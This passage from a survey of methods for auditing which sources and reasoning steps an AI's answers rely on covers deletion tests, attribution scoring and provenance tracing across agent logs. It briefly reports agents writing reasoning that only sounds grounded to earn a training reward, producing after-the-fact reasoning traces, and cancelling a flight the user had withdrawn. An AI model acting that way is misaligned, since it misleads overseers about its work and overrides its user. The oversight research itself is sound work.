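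Part of this failure arises because the test measures a step's effect on the next sentence, not on the conclusion. In one problem about a runner, the influential step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model no longer wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters" next and instead began a sentence about what to find first. It may well have reached the same total anyway. A participant looking for the information that the calculation needed would have picked a different step. An auditor cares about the conclusion, so it is better to let the model finish after each deletion and compare the conclusions. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer that one step depends on another just because the text reads that way.

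Deleting a step may also leave the answer unchanged because the model can recover the missing content from another step. Altering a step is more informative if the auditor can work out in advance what conclusion the altered step implies. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built problems that make this possible. The prompt listed facts about made-up words, so the model could not know them from training. Each question required the model to chain two to six facts and write down every intermediate result. For each step, they worked out what the final answer would be if that step had named a different word. They counted the step as load-bearing only if making that change produced exactly that answer.

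They made the change in two ways. They edited the word in the written step, or they left the text alone and replaced the activations at that step with activations from a run in which the step named the other word. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Change | Produced the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Edited the written step | 88.2% |
| Replaced activations at the step | 76.9% |
| Replaced activations at a random position | 11.3% |
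| Replaced activations after the answer | 0% |

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text of a model's reasoning steps overstates how much the model relies on them, especially on easy problems. The gap was about 20 points for chains of two facts and 7 points for chains of six. An edited step may affect the answer because the model rereads a transcript that now contradicts itself, which isn't quite the same as having relied on the original step.

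Some of the gap may come from the activation method, however. The researchers also replaced the activations of a fact in the prompt that the model had to use for a step, and the model gave the predicted answer only 83 percent of the time. The method therefore seems to miss some real dependence. Most auditors can edit only text, so they can treat the share of steps that pass a text edit as an upper bound, as the researchers advise.

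Even if the conclusion depended on a reasoning step, that step may not have come from a retrieved document. The auditor has to check this separately by tracing the step back to its own inputs.

### Comparing steps with the passages they cite

Checking reasoning against the retrieved text is easier and often reveals problems. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the reasoning that search agents wrote after each search was grounded in the results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, Search-R1 scored 0.564 out of 1 and the best agent, a version of ReSearch, scored 0.586. The judge compares texts, so these scores measure how well the search results support the written reasoning. When the researchers rewarded an agent for grounded reasoning during training, its score rose by around 14 percent, but an agent could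 also earn that reward by learning to write reasoning that sounds grounded.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, add an intervention to this kind of check. The model writes its reasoning as a list of claims, each with the passages it cites and a stated confidence $o$. A separate model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the full text entails the claim, $p_1$. The researchers then replace the cited passages with the word "REDACTED" and the verifier estimates the probability again, $p_0$. The comparison uses a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, here in bits:

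$$D(a \,\|\, b) = a \log_2 \frac{a}{b} + (1-a) \log_2 \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

A claim requires $D(o \,\|\, p_0)$ bits of evidence, and its passages supply $D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)$. The audit flags the step if the passages supply less than the claim requires. Suppose the model states a confidence of $o = 0.9$, and the verifier gives the claim a probability of $p_1 = 0.6$ with the passages and $p_0 = 0.05$ without them. The claim requires 3.4 bits but the passages supply only 1.7, so the audit flags the step.

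The formula measures how far a passage moves the verifier's confidence but not in which direction, so a passage that counts against a claim can pass. If the verifier's confidence falls from 0.5 without the passage to 0.05 with it, the passage supplies 0.71 bits, more than the 0.53 that a confidence of 0.9 requires. An auditor should therefore also check that $p_1$ is higher than $p_0$.

On artificial lookup tasks with 2,048 tokens of filler, answers were right 99.5 percent of the time when the reasoning passed the check and 63.7 percent when it failed. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, the figures were 83.3 and 61.5 percent, and only 21 percent of the reasoning passed. Failing the check on QuALITY is weak evidence of a wrong answer, since most answers whose reasoning failed were correct.

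The redaction test reruns the verifier without the passage, but it doesn't rerun the model that wrote the answer. The scores are therefore the verifier's estimate of how much the passages support each claim, and they don't show whether the passages influenced the answer. If a model recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that says so, the claim passes. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce a valid-looking trace after the fact. To test influence, the auditor would have to redact the passage and rerun the model that wrote the answer.

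### Reasoning that the task requires

Defenders of written reasoning can reply that some problems take more steps than a network can complete without writing anything down. For those problems, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back, so the text is part of the computation and an auditor can learn from it.

The experiment with made-up words supports this. Qwen3-4B could not answer from memory, and the share of its reasoning steps that the answer depended on stayed between 75 and 79 percent regardless of chain length. But harder problems do not guarantee that a model relies on the steps it writes. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 68 percent for chains of two facts to 30 percent for chains of six, even though the researchers tested only runs in which the model answered correctly.

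Many questions that people put to search systems also don't need written reasoning. When Naphade had models reason before answering the controversial questions, the probability of "yes" moved by less than half a percentage point on average. In *Beyond Correctness*, two versions of Search-R1 got 48.0 and 48.8 percent of answers exactly right on Natural Questions, but the answer appeared in the last block of reasoning 81 percent of the time for the first version and 3 percent for the second.

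A model may need its written reasoning in some runs and not in others. The simplest way for an auditor to check a particular run is to give the model the same documents and have it answer several times without writing any reasoning. If it keeps reaching the same conclusion, it didn't need the reasoning, and the text deserves less weight. If it doesn't, the written steps probably contributed to the conclusion and are worth editing one by one to see whether the conclusion changes.

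A model may need its written reasoning to reach a conclusion even if that reasoning didn't come from the retrieved sources. For example, it may need to write that a drug was approved in 2019 before it can calculate when a patent expires, whether it took the year from a retrieved page or learned it in training.

### When the provider shows only a summary

Some companies do not release their models' reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used OpenAI models to assess 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. OpenAI charged for an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of internal reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, without ever showing that reasoning. It could return a short summary, but this was empty in 50, 20 and 7 percent of cases under the three prompts. The researchers did not score the summaries because a summary is at most a compressed and possibly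 unfaithful version of the reasoning.

An auditor in this position can't run the step tests. Deleting a sentence from the summary would reveal nothing, because the model's answer followed from the hidden text. The auditor could ask the model to lay out numbered steps in its visible answer, but the model may have settled on its conclusion before writing them. The auditor can also test edited versions of those steps only if the provider lets them supply the start of a reply for the model to continue.

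The search queries, tool calls, answer and citations remain visible. The queries can show that the model had the answer before any document supplied it. The planting test still works, because the auditor only needs to control the passages and see the citations. Redaction scores also work if the visible answer links its claims to passages, because the auditor can run the verifier independently.

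## Tracing a conclusion back through intermediate steps

An agent that works through many steps often doesn't take its conclusion directly from a document. It might read a long report at step 3, write a two-sentence summary at step 4 and answer from that summary at step 20. An auditor then has to trace the conclusion back to the summary, and the summary back to the report.

Many programs can estimate how much each earlier piece of text influenced a chosen piece of output. Some use the model's attention, while others remove text and measure what changes. People usually run these scorers once, on the final answer and everything before it. In this example, the scorer would give the summary a high score and the report a low one, because the model had little reason to return to the report after summarizing it. Deleting the report from the input at step 20 might change nothing, since the summary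 would still be there. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls this failure provenance collapse. The low score may be accurate for step 20, but an auditor who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the report hardly mattered to the run.

### Scoring again at every turn

Tokengeist is software that repeats the scoring at each intermediate turn. It takes a recorded conversation, in which every turn is a system message, a user message, a tool result or something the model wrote, and works backward:

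1. The auditor picks a target span, which is a piece of text in one of the model's turns, such as a date or a claim.
2. A scorer rates every earlier sentence for its influence on the target. Each earlier turn gets the score of its highest-rated sentence.
3. The software keeps the three highest-scoring turns.
4. If one of these is a user or system message, the trace stops there, because the content came from outside the model.
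5. If it is a tool result, the software moves to the model turn that made the call. This needs no scoring, because a tool wrote the result and the log shows which call produced it.
6. If it is one of the model's own turns, including a tool call, the software makes that whole turn the new target and scores everything before it.
7. The trace ends when every branch has reached an outside message or is eight links long.

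The software then prunes the weaker links. If $s(v,u)$ is the score of the link from turn $v$ back to an earlier turn $u$, the link stays only if

$$s(v,u) \ge 0.85 \times \max_{u'} s(v,u').$$

For example, if a turn has links that score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.04, the cutoff is 0.085, which removes the third link. Tang and colleagues use a relative cutoff because attention scores are small, typically 0.01 to 0.15, and aren't comparable across turns.

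The scorer can be replaced. The simplest one averages attention over all the model's layers and heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes another, which learns how much weight to give each head, because raw attention identifies sources well in some models and very inaccurately in others. ContextCite, which removes text, can also serve as the scorer.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the method with an airline's customer-service agent, which tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. These are the turns that matter:

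| Turn | Content | Place in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | The agent promises a full refund from the insurance | Target |
| 27 | Confirmation that the booking has been cancelled | Top-scoring turn in a single pass |
| 24 | The agent decides that the customer is eligible | Intermediate turn |
| 23 | The customer gives a health reason for cancelling | Endpoint |
| 9 | A lookup result shows that the booking has insurance | Tool result |
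| 3 | The customer gives a user ID | Endpoint |

A single pass ranks turn 27 first and misses turns 23 and 3. Turn 27 contains nothing about insurance, so reading it can't confirm or refute the agent's promise. Repeated scoring leads from turn 28 to turn 24, where the path splits. One branch ends at the health reason in turn 23. The other goes to the lookup result in turn 9, then to the call that fetched it, and eventually to the user ID in turn 3 that made the lookup possible.

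An audit of retrieved sources needs to find turn 9, where the insurance information entered the conversation. Tokengeist traces further back to what led to the lookup, so an auditor using the same method should list every tool result along the path, not only the endpoints. The rest of the path shows how the agent came to retrieve that information.

The same approach can locate the origin of an error. In one conversation, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrected the request to only the hotel. The agent cancelled the flight anyway. The correct trace for its confirmation message leads to the original request, which the agent had followed, rather than to the correction it should have followed.

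### Comparing traces with reference graphs

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 3,970 target spans from 685 conversations. Of these, 109 conversations came from ConFETTI, a set of dialogues about tasks such as banking and travel, and 576 came from TauBench, in which an agent handles airline and retail customers. TauBench has the longer chains, with an average of 6.9 links between a target and its furthest source, against 3.6 for ConFETTI. With averaged attention as the scorer, source recall, the share of endpoints that the trace found, rose from between 11 and 38 percent to between 82 and 94 percent, depending on the model and dataset. Averaged over four small open models, the results were:

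| Measure | ConFETTI, single pass | ConFETTI, repeated | TauBench, single pass | TauBench, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source recall | 33.7% | 91.9% | 15.4% | 86.9% |
| Correct turns (F1) | 43.1% | 80.1% | 22.1% | 68.5% |
| Correct links (F1) | 38.4% | 70.3% | 18.8% | 52.5% |

F1 is a combined measure that falls if the trace misses correct items or includes wrong ones.

The source recall figures are the most impressive, but they are weak evidence that a trace found the right documents. The benchmark treats every tool result as dependent on the call that produced it, so a tool result is never an endpoint, and source recall mostly measures whether the trace got back to something the user wrote. The score for correct turns is a better measure of whether the trace also found the right search results and lookups, and on TauBench that score leaves considerable room for error.

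Following tool results back to their calls accounts for little of the gain in source recall on TauBench. Adding that rule to a single pass raised recall by at most 4 points, while repeated scoring added between 33 and 71. A single pass also finds fewer sources when they are more links or more turns away. On ConFETTI, it found 65 percent of sources that were one link away and within four turns, 30 percent of those two or three links away and within four turns, and 32 percent of those one link away but ten or more turns back. Repeated scoring found around 90 percent in all three groups.

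These scores depend on the accuracy of the reference graphs, all of which language models drew. GPT-5.4 chose the target spans and drew a first set of graphs. An automatic check found defects in 18.9 percent of them, such as quotations that did not appear in the cited turn or links that ran forward in time. Three of the researchers reviewed the graphs for 100 targets and accepted 95, some with minor problems. Three newer models then drew the graphs again with a better prompt, and a majority vote chose the final version. For 52 targets where the models disagreed or nearly did, one researcher decided without knowing which model had drawn which graph. The final graphs passed all the automatic checks.

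The models that drew the graphs read only the transcript, so the graphs record where a careful reader would say the information came from. Much of the benchmark seems to test this kind of reading. Tang and colleagues replaced attention with a scorer that compares only the meaning of sentences and uses nothing from inside the model. With repeated scoring, it still reached a source recall of 76.5 percent on TauBench, although its score for correct links was only 14.7 percent. A trace can therefore find the right source without any evidence about what the model was doing.

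### When a different model does the tracing

Attention-based scorers need access to a model's attention weights. The TauBench agent was GPT-4.1, which is closed, so Tang and colleagues ran open models on its transcripts and used those models' attention instead. That attention reflects how the open model connects the text, which may differ from how GPT-4.1 produced it.

To see how much this matters, they had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the model's turns in all of the ConFETTI conversations and 129 of the TauBench ones, keeping the users' messages and tool results. A rewritten tool call counted only if it matched the recorded call, which happened 44 to 51 percent of the time. They then scored targets for which the model had written all of its turns on the path. Repeated scoring again beat a single pass with every attention-based scorer. Llama's score for correct turns on ConFETTI was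 88.4 percent on its own transcripts and 81.7 percent on the original versions, though the difference is probably due in part to the surviving targets having shorter chains.

Even with the right model, the auditor needs the exact input. In 36 of Llama's turns, recomputing attention from the finished transcript reproduced the attention from the original generation almost perfectly. Leaving out the system prompt changed the three highest-scoring turns in every TauBench case and 92 percent of the ConFETTI cases.

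Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give stronger reasons for caution about using one model to explain another. They asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time and measured how much each model's preference for "yes" or "no" changed. To compare two models, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other model's scores explains. Between open and closed models, the median $r^2$ was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text.

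Attention looked more consistent across open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90. But one open model's attention predicted almost none of the variation in another's removal effects, with a median $r^2$ of 0.005. So when several open models attend to the same passage, this shows where the information was available but is poor evidence that a closed model used that passage.

### Tracing an agent's action through its history

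Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, take a different approach, which starts at the beginning of the run. They reveal the log to the model one component at a time, where a component is a user message, tool result, memory item or reasoning step. After each one they measure how likely the model is to take the action it eventually took. For an action $a$ and components $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, the score of component $i$ is

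$$g_i = \log P(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log P(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1}).$$

This largely avoids provenance collapse, because the report enters the input before its summary. If the report already makes the final answer likely, the report gets the credit and the summary adds little. But the score depends on the order in which the agent read the documents. If two documents give the same fact, the first may get nearly all the credit, even if the second alone would have been enough to support the answer.

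Within a high-scoring component, Qian and colleagues score each sentence $s$ in two ways. Let $C$ be the log up to and including that component, and $C \setminus s$ the same text without the sentence:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log P(a \mid s) - \log P(a \mid C)$$

Drop measures whether the sentence is necessary, and Hold measures whether it is sufficient. Qian and colleagues add the two scores. The term for the full text cancels, so the sum compares the sentence alone with the text without that sentence. An auditor should keep the two scores separate, because they can't tell from the sum which one made a sentence score highly.

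In one test, an agent read an internal memo and answered two questions about it. The user's request and the memo received the highest scores. Within the memo, the highest-scoring sentences gave a safe's new combination and a new meeting place, the facts in the answer. This was an easy case because the model could hardly have learned the combination in training.

In eight test runs that the researchers constructed, all five human annotators had chosen the method's top-ranked sentence 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for removing each sentence in turn. The difference is small for so few runs. The annotators also judged influence by reading, which people do poorly, as Levy and colleagues found with reasoning steps.

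Asking a language model to find the faulty step in the log takes less computation. In *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), a model read each log backward in a single call and identified the faulty step in 72.7 percent of 60 artificial runs with known faults. The method relies on the agent naming its sources in its reasoning, with phrases such as "According to the KB" (knowledge base). Because the agent declares these links itself, the result is weak evidence that a source influenced the conclusion.

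### Tracing within one reasoning text

Provenance collapse also occurs within a single piece of reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes it in models that reason about images, where most of the credit for the answer went to the intermediate words and little to the image.

An auditor has to divide a reasoning text into steps, because a log only divides a conversation into turns. *TRACES* (2026) lists four common methods: cutting at every sentence or token, cutting at paragraphs, prompting the model to insert markers as it writes, and asking a model to divide the text afterwards. Cutting at paragraphs seems to be the most popular, but researchers have not agreed on what counts as a step. *AbductionBench* (2026) has a sensible default rule, which is to keep the model's own numbering or paragraphs where these mark steps, and otherwise to cut where the model starts doing something different.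 *StepWiser* (2025) similarly gives each step a single purpose.

How a text is divided into steps can affect which runs an audit covers. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a rule that excluded texts with fewer than two recognizable steps removed none of the problems for some models and 14 percent for another. An auditor should therefore choose the rule before scoring anything. Splitting a step that combines facts from two documents also helps, because removing the whole step would remove both facts.

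#### Multiplying influence along paths

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, connect each step to everything before it. A scorer first gives $T_{ij}$, the direct influence of item $j$ on step $i$, where an item is a part of the input or an earlier step. They set negative scores to zero and divide so that the scores for each step add up to 1:

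$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

The influence along a path is the product of its links, and the total influence of one item on another is the sum over all paths between them. In matrix form, with $I$ as the identity matrix, this is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

$A$ contains the direct links, $A^2$ contains the paths with one intermediate step, and so on. The series ends because influence runs only forward in time.

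As an invented example, suppose document 1 gives a drug's approval year as 2019 and document 2 gives its market exclusivity as seven years. The model writes the year (step 1), then the period (step 2), and concludes that exclusivity ends in 2026 (step 3). Leaving out the question for simplicity, the normalized scores might be:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
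| Step 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| Step 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | |
| Step 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Judged by the direct links alone, document 2 influenced the conclusion three times as much as document 1. Adding the paths through steps 1 and 2 gives

$$\text{Document 1: } 0.05 + 0.50(0.90) + 0.30(0.10 + 0.20 \times 0.90) = 0.584$$

$$\text{Document 2: } 0.15 + 0.50(0.10) + 0.30(0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.10) = 0.416$$

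Document 1 now has the larger share, mostly because the conclusion depends on step 1 and step 1 depends on document 1.

Walker and Ewetz tested the scores by deleting input sentences in order of attributed influence and measuring how quickly the original output became less likely. Across five scorers, four models and three datasets, their method beat direct attribution in all 120 comparisons, by 11 to 16 percent on average depending on the test set. They also added irrelevant sentences to math problems and measured what percentage of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. With a scorer that replaces sentences, their method raised this percentage from 26 to 44 for Llama 3 8B, but still misjudged more than half of the necessary sentences.

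Another limitation is that Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero, so a document that counted against the conclusion appears to have had no effect. When they kept the negative scores and skipped the normalization, some totals became very large and others cancelled out. *DeltaTrace* (2026) presents a newer method that tracks both support and opposition. Walker and Ewetz also caution that their graph is a simplified picture of how influence spreads and doesn't directly describe the network's computation.

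#### Fitting an equation for each step

AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduce, works by removal. It deletes one part of the input or one earlier step, keeps the rest of the text as the model originally wrote it, and measures how likely the model now finds each later step. For step $y_t$ with $n$ tokens, the measure is the average log-probability per token:

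$$S_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(\text{token } j \mid \text{everything before it})$$

AttriCoT then fits a linear equation for each step:

$$S_t \approx \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,[x_s \text{ present}] + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,[y_\tau \text{ present}] + \gamma_t$$

Each bracket is 1 if that part of the input ($x_s$) or earlier step ($y_\tau$) is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the influence scores, and $\gamma_t$ estimates how likely the step would be with nothing before it. The model processes existing text without generating any, so the method needs one pass for each part removed. If the auditor removes only one part at a time and adds no penalty for large coefficients, each coefficient is the fall in $S_t$ when that part is missing.

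In the drug example, the conclusion's average log-probability might be −0.20 with everything present:

| Removed | Log-probability of step 3 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Document 2 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Step 1 | −1.90 | 1.70 |
| Step 2 | −1.10 | 0.90 |

Without step 1, the conclusion's tokens are on average less than a fifth as likely. Removing document 1 hardly changes their likelihood because step 1 still states the year. To find the document, the auditor looks at the equation for step 1, where removing document 1 might lower the log-probability by 2.5. AttriCoT gives the links, but the auditor has to follow them backward.

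Wei and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-ranked parts, up to 20 percent, and measuring how much less likely a step became. They used four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on math, science and logic problems. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, AttriCoT scored 3 to 19 percent higher than the stronger version of Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences. It also scored far higher than asking a model to rank the steps, and at least 1.9 times as high as a method that edits attention in one layer. Thought Anchors scored slightly higher for one model on logic puzzles.

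The test somewhat favors AttriCoT, because both measure how removing parts changes log-probabilities. A linear equation can also miss cases where two parts matter only together, or where either one is enough on its own. The method needs a provider that returns probabilities for text the auditor supplies. Chlenski and colleagues excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families from their comparison because these models don't provide log-probabilities.

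### Checking a path one link at a time

Errors accumulate along a path. If each link has a 90 percent chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, a path of seven links has only a 48 percent chance of being entirely right. On TauBench, the longest path averages roughly seven links.

Some of these methods also report a path even when none exists. With its default settings, Tokengeist keeps the best-scoring earlier turn even if every score is tiny, so it usually links an invented claim to an earlier turn. The attribution graph divides all the credit among the text in the input, leaving none for parametric memory. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory, the documents and the question still receive shares that add up to 1. AttriCoT's $\gamma_t$ allows for memory, but it is estimated from small removals, and running the model without the documents is a better check.

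For these reasons, a traced path is a list of links to test by removal. The auditor should run the tests on the model that produced the conclusion, even if another model did the tracing, and start with the link nearest the conclusion. In the airline example, the auditor takes the exact input for turn 28, removes the eligibility decision from turn 24, generates turn 28 several times, and compares these replies with several from the unchanged input. The lookup result from turn 9 is probably still in the input, so the model might work out the eligibility again. The auditor should therefore also remove the lookup result alone, and then both the lookup result and the eligibility decision.

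The auditor next tests whether turn 24 depended on turn 9 by removing the insurance information from the input for turn 24 and generating the eligibility decision again. Removing turn 9 only from the final input would miss this link, because that input already contains the decision. It also helps to remove a few documents that the trace left out, in case the scorer overlooked one.

Even if both links pass, the conclusion may not depend on the document. Suppose a summary takes a revenue figure from a report and a company's name from the user's question, and the conclusion uses only the name. The summary depends on the report and the conclusion depends on the summary, but changing the figure in the report would not change the conclusion. To rule this out, the auditor has to change the figure in the report, let the model write a new summary, and have it draw a new conclusion from that summary.

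## Removing sources from a single model call

The simplest removal test covers one model call. The auditor takes the exact input from the log, removes one source, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much less likely the model is to produce its original response. Because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, software can feed it the original response and multiply the probabilities of that response's tokens, without generating new text.

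Researchers call this leave-one-out scoring. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a source $s_i$ as

$$\text{LOO}(s_i) = \log P(R \mid Q, C) - \log P(R \mid Q, C \setminus s_i),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $C$ is all the sources in the input and $R$ is the original response. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that the response is half as likely without the source, and a score of 2.3 means that it is a tenth as likely. A negative score means that the source made the response less likely.

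A high score means that removing the source, while keeping the rest of the input, makes the response much less likely. If the score is near zero, the rest of the input or the model's memory was enough to make the response about as likely without the source.

### Scoring many sources together with ContextCite

With $n$ sources, leave-one-out takes $n+1$ passes through the model, which is slow if the sources are the sentences of a long article. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many sources at once and works out their separate effects afterwards:

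1. Divide the documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Flip a fair coin for each source and delete the ones that come up tails.
3. Measure the probability of the original response with the sources that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random subsets. Each repetition is one ablation.
5. Fit a linear equation that predicts the result from which sources were present. The weight on each source is its score.

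The equation is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the original response, $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $w_i$ is its score and $b$ is a constant. The left side is the log-odds of the response. ContextCite predicts log-odds because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can take any value.

Normally, 32 measurements can't determine a hundred weights, but ContextCite can estimate them using the lasso, a fitting method that penalizes large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This works if only a few sources matter. In tests on summaries and question answering, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when removed. The number of ablations needed then grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but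 only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98, that accounted for most of the response.

Researchers use two measures to test how good the scores are. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are removed. A larger drop means that the method found more influential sources. For the linear datamodeling score, researchers draw new random subsets of the sources, add up the scores of the sources in each subset, and measure the probability of the response given that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the totals and the probabilities, and a value of 1 means that both rank the subsets in the same order. Both measures are still in use, for example in *How Context Attribution Handles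 What the Model Already Knows* (2026).

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarize). With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, a gradient-based method and one that compares the meaning of sentences. Using up to 256 ablations could improve its scores. By definition, no method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single source whose removal matters most, so the main advantages of ContextCite are that it needs fewer passes through the model and makes predictions for groups of sources. The TyDi QA articles averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out needed about five times as many passes there as ContextCite with 32 ablations.

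ContextCite's scores describe inputs in which about half the sources are missing, and the model may behave differently when it has all of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few ablations out of the fit and checking whether the equation predicts them. If it doesn't, the auditor shouldn't rely on the scores.

### When two documents state the same fact

Suppose documents A and B both give the year in which a drug won approval, and the model states that year. The probabilities below are invented:

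| Documents in the input | Probability of the response | Log-odds | Log-odds predicted by a linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | 3.892 | 5.393 |
| A only | 0.97 | 3.476 | 1.975 |
| B only | 0.97 | 3.476 | 1.975 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.944 | −1.443 |

Leave-one-out compares the first row with the second or third, so each document scores $3.892 - 3.476 \approx 0.42$ in log-odds. Removing both documents lowers the log-odds by 6.84 and makes the response very unlikely. Leave-one-out misses this effect because it removes only one document at a time, and the remaining document is enough to keep the response likely. An auditor who saw only the leave-one-out scores might therefore wrongly conclude that the documents hardly mattered.

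A linear fit does include it. If all four rows count equally and there is no lasso penalty, the weight on A is the average of its effect when B is present and its effect when B is missing:

$$w_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3.892 - 3.476) + (3.476 + 2.944)\big] \approx 3.42$$

B gets the same weight, and the two weights add up to the full 6.84. But the last column of the table shows that the fit is off by 1.5 in every row. It predicts that removing one document would lower the probability to 0.88, when the probability actually stays at 0.97.

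The weights also don't show how the documents work together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model needs two texts, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. If the probability were 0.98 with both texts and 0.05 otherwise, each would again get a weight of 3.42, but leave-one-out would give each 6.84. A leave-one-out score far below a source's linear weight therefore suggests that another source can substitute for that one, and a score far above it suggests that the sources depend on each other.

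With more copies, a linear fit also starts to miss the effect. Suppose five documents state the year, and any one of them raises the log-odds from −2.94 to 3.48, with further copies adding nothing. Each document matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one random subset out of 16. Its weight is therefore about 0.40, and the five weights add up to only 2.0. With ten copies, there is about a 3 percent chance that any of 32 random subsets leaves out all ten.

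The remedy is to remove every copy of a fact together. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes with long PDFs, which often repeat a chart's figures in the text or summary. They gave four models six pages that contained at least two copies of a fact. They first masked only the evidence the dataset's creators had marked, then masked every copy they had found.

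| Model | Answers correct before masking | Still correct, marked evidence masked | Still correct, all copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, between 41 and 56 percent of the correct answers survived the first mask but not the second. Masking random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers. The samples are small, and some answers survived the second mask because the figure was still visible in a chart or logo. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the text model, the marked passage scored about a third of what it scored without a copy, while all the copies together scored about as much as a single passage normally would.

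Copies are also common, probably because a retriever selects text that matches the question, and every copy matches. In MMDocRAG, a dataset of questions with retrieved passages and images, 52 percent of the questions Yuan and colleagues examined had a fact that at least two candidates could support. A language model labeled which candidates supported each fact, but two people who checked a sample found that most of its mistakes were missed copies.

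An auditor has to find all the copies of a fact before removing them. Searching for the figure alone, such as "41%", can also return unrelated passages. Yuan and colleagues had a model write out the fact, search for passages that might contain it and check whether each passage states the same fact. Masking the passages that passed the check had 78 percent of the effect of masking all the annotated copies. The search still missed many copies, so an answer that stays the same after masking may depend on one of those.

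If the answer fails only when all copies of the fact are removed, the answer depended on that fact, and at least one of the documents supplied it. No combination of removals shows which copy the model used. The auditor could put a different year in each document and see which year the model repeats, but this only shows which document the model follows when the documents disagree. The model may have used more than one of them when they agreed.

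Some methods deliberately score only what each source adds to the others. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose RISE, a score that measures how much information a source gives about the output beyond what the rest of the input gives. Their formula gives two exact duplicates a score of zero each. This doesn't match their analogy of asking two people for directions and getting the same advice, where they say the first person should get most of the credit. RISE can identify a source that nothing else could replace, but a zero is not evidence that the model didn't use a source.

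### Searching for the smallest set that changes the answer

*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that looks for group effects directly. RAGE removes each document alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and generates a new answer each time. It stops when the answer changes or when it reaches a limit on the number of tests. Among groups of the same size, it first tries those whose documents seem most relevant, judged by the model's attention or the retriever's scores. In the drug example, it would remove A, then B, then both, and report the pair.

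RAGE can also start with no documents and look for the smallest set sufficient to produce the answer, whereas removing documents finds a set necessary for it. The two searches can give very different results. In one demonstration, a model counted Novak Djokovic's Player of the Year awards from 2010 to 2019, with one document for each year. RAGE identified five documents as the smallest set needed for the correct answer of five, but removing just one of them might well have changed the count to four.

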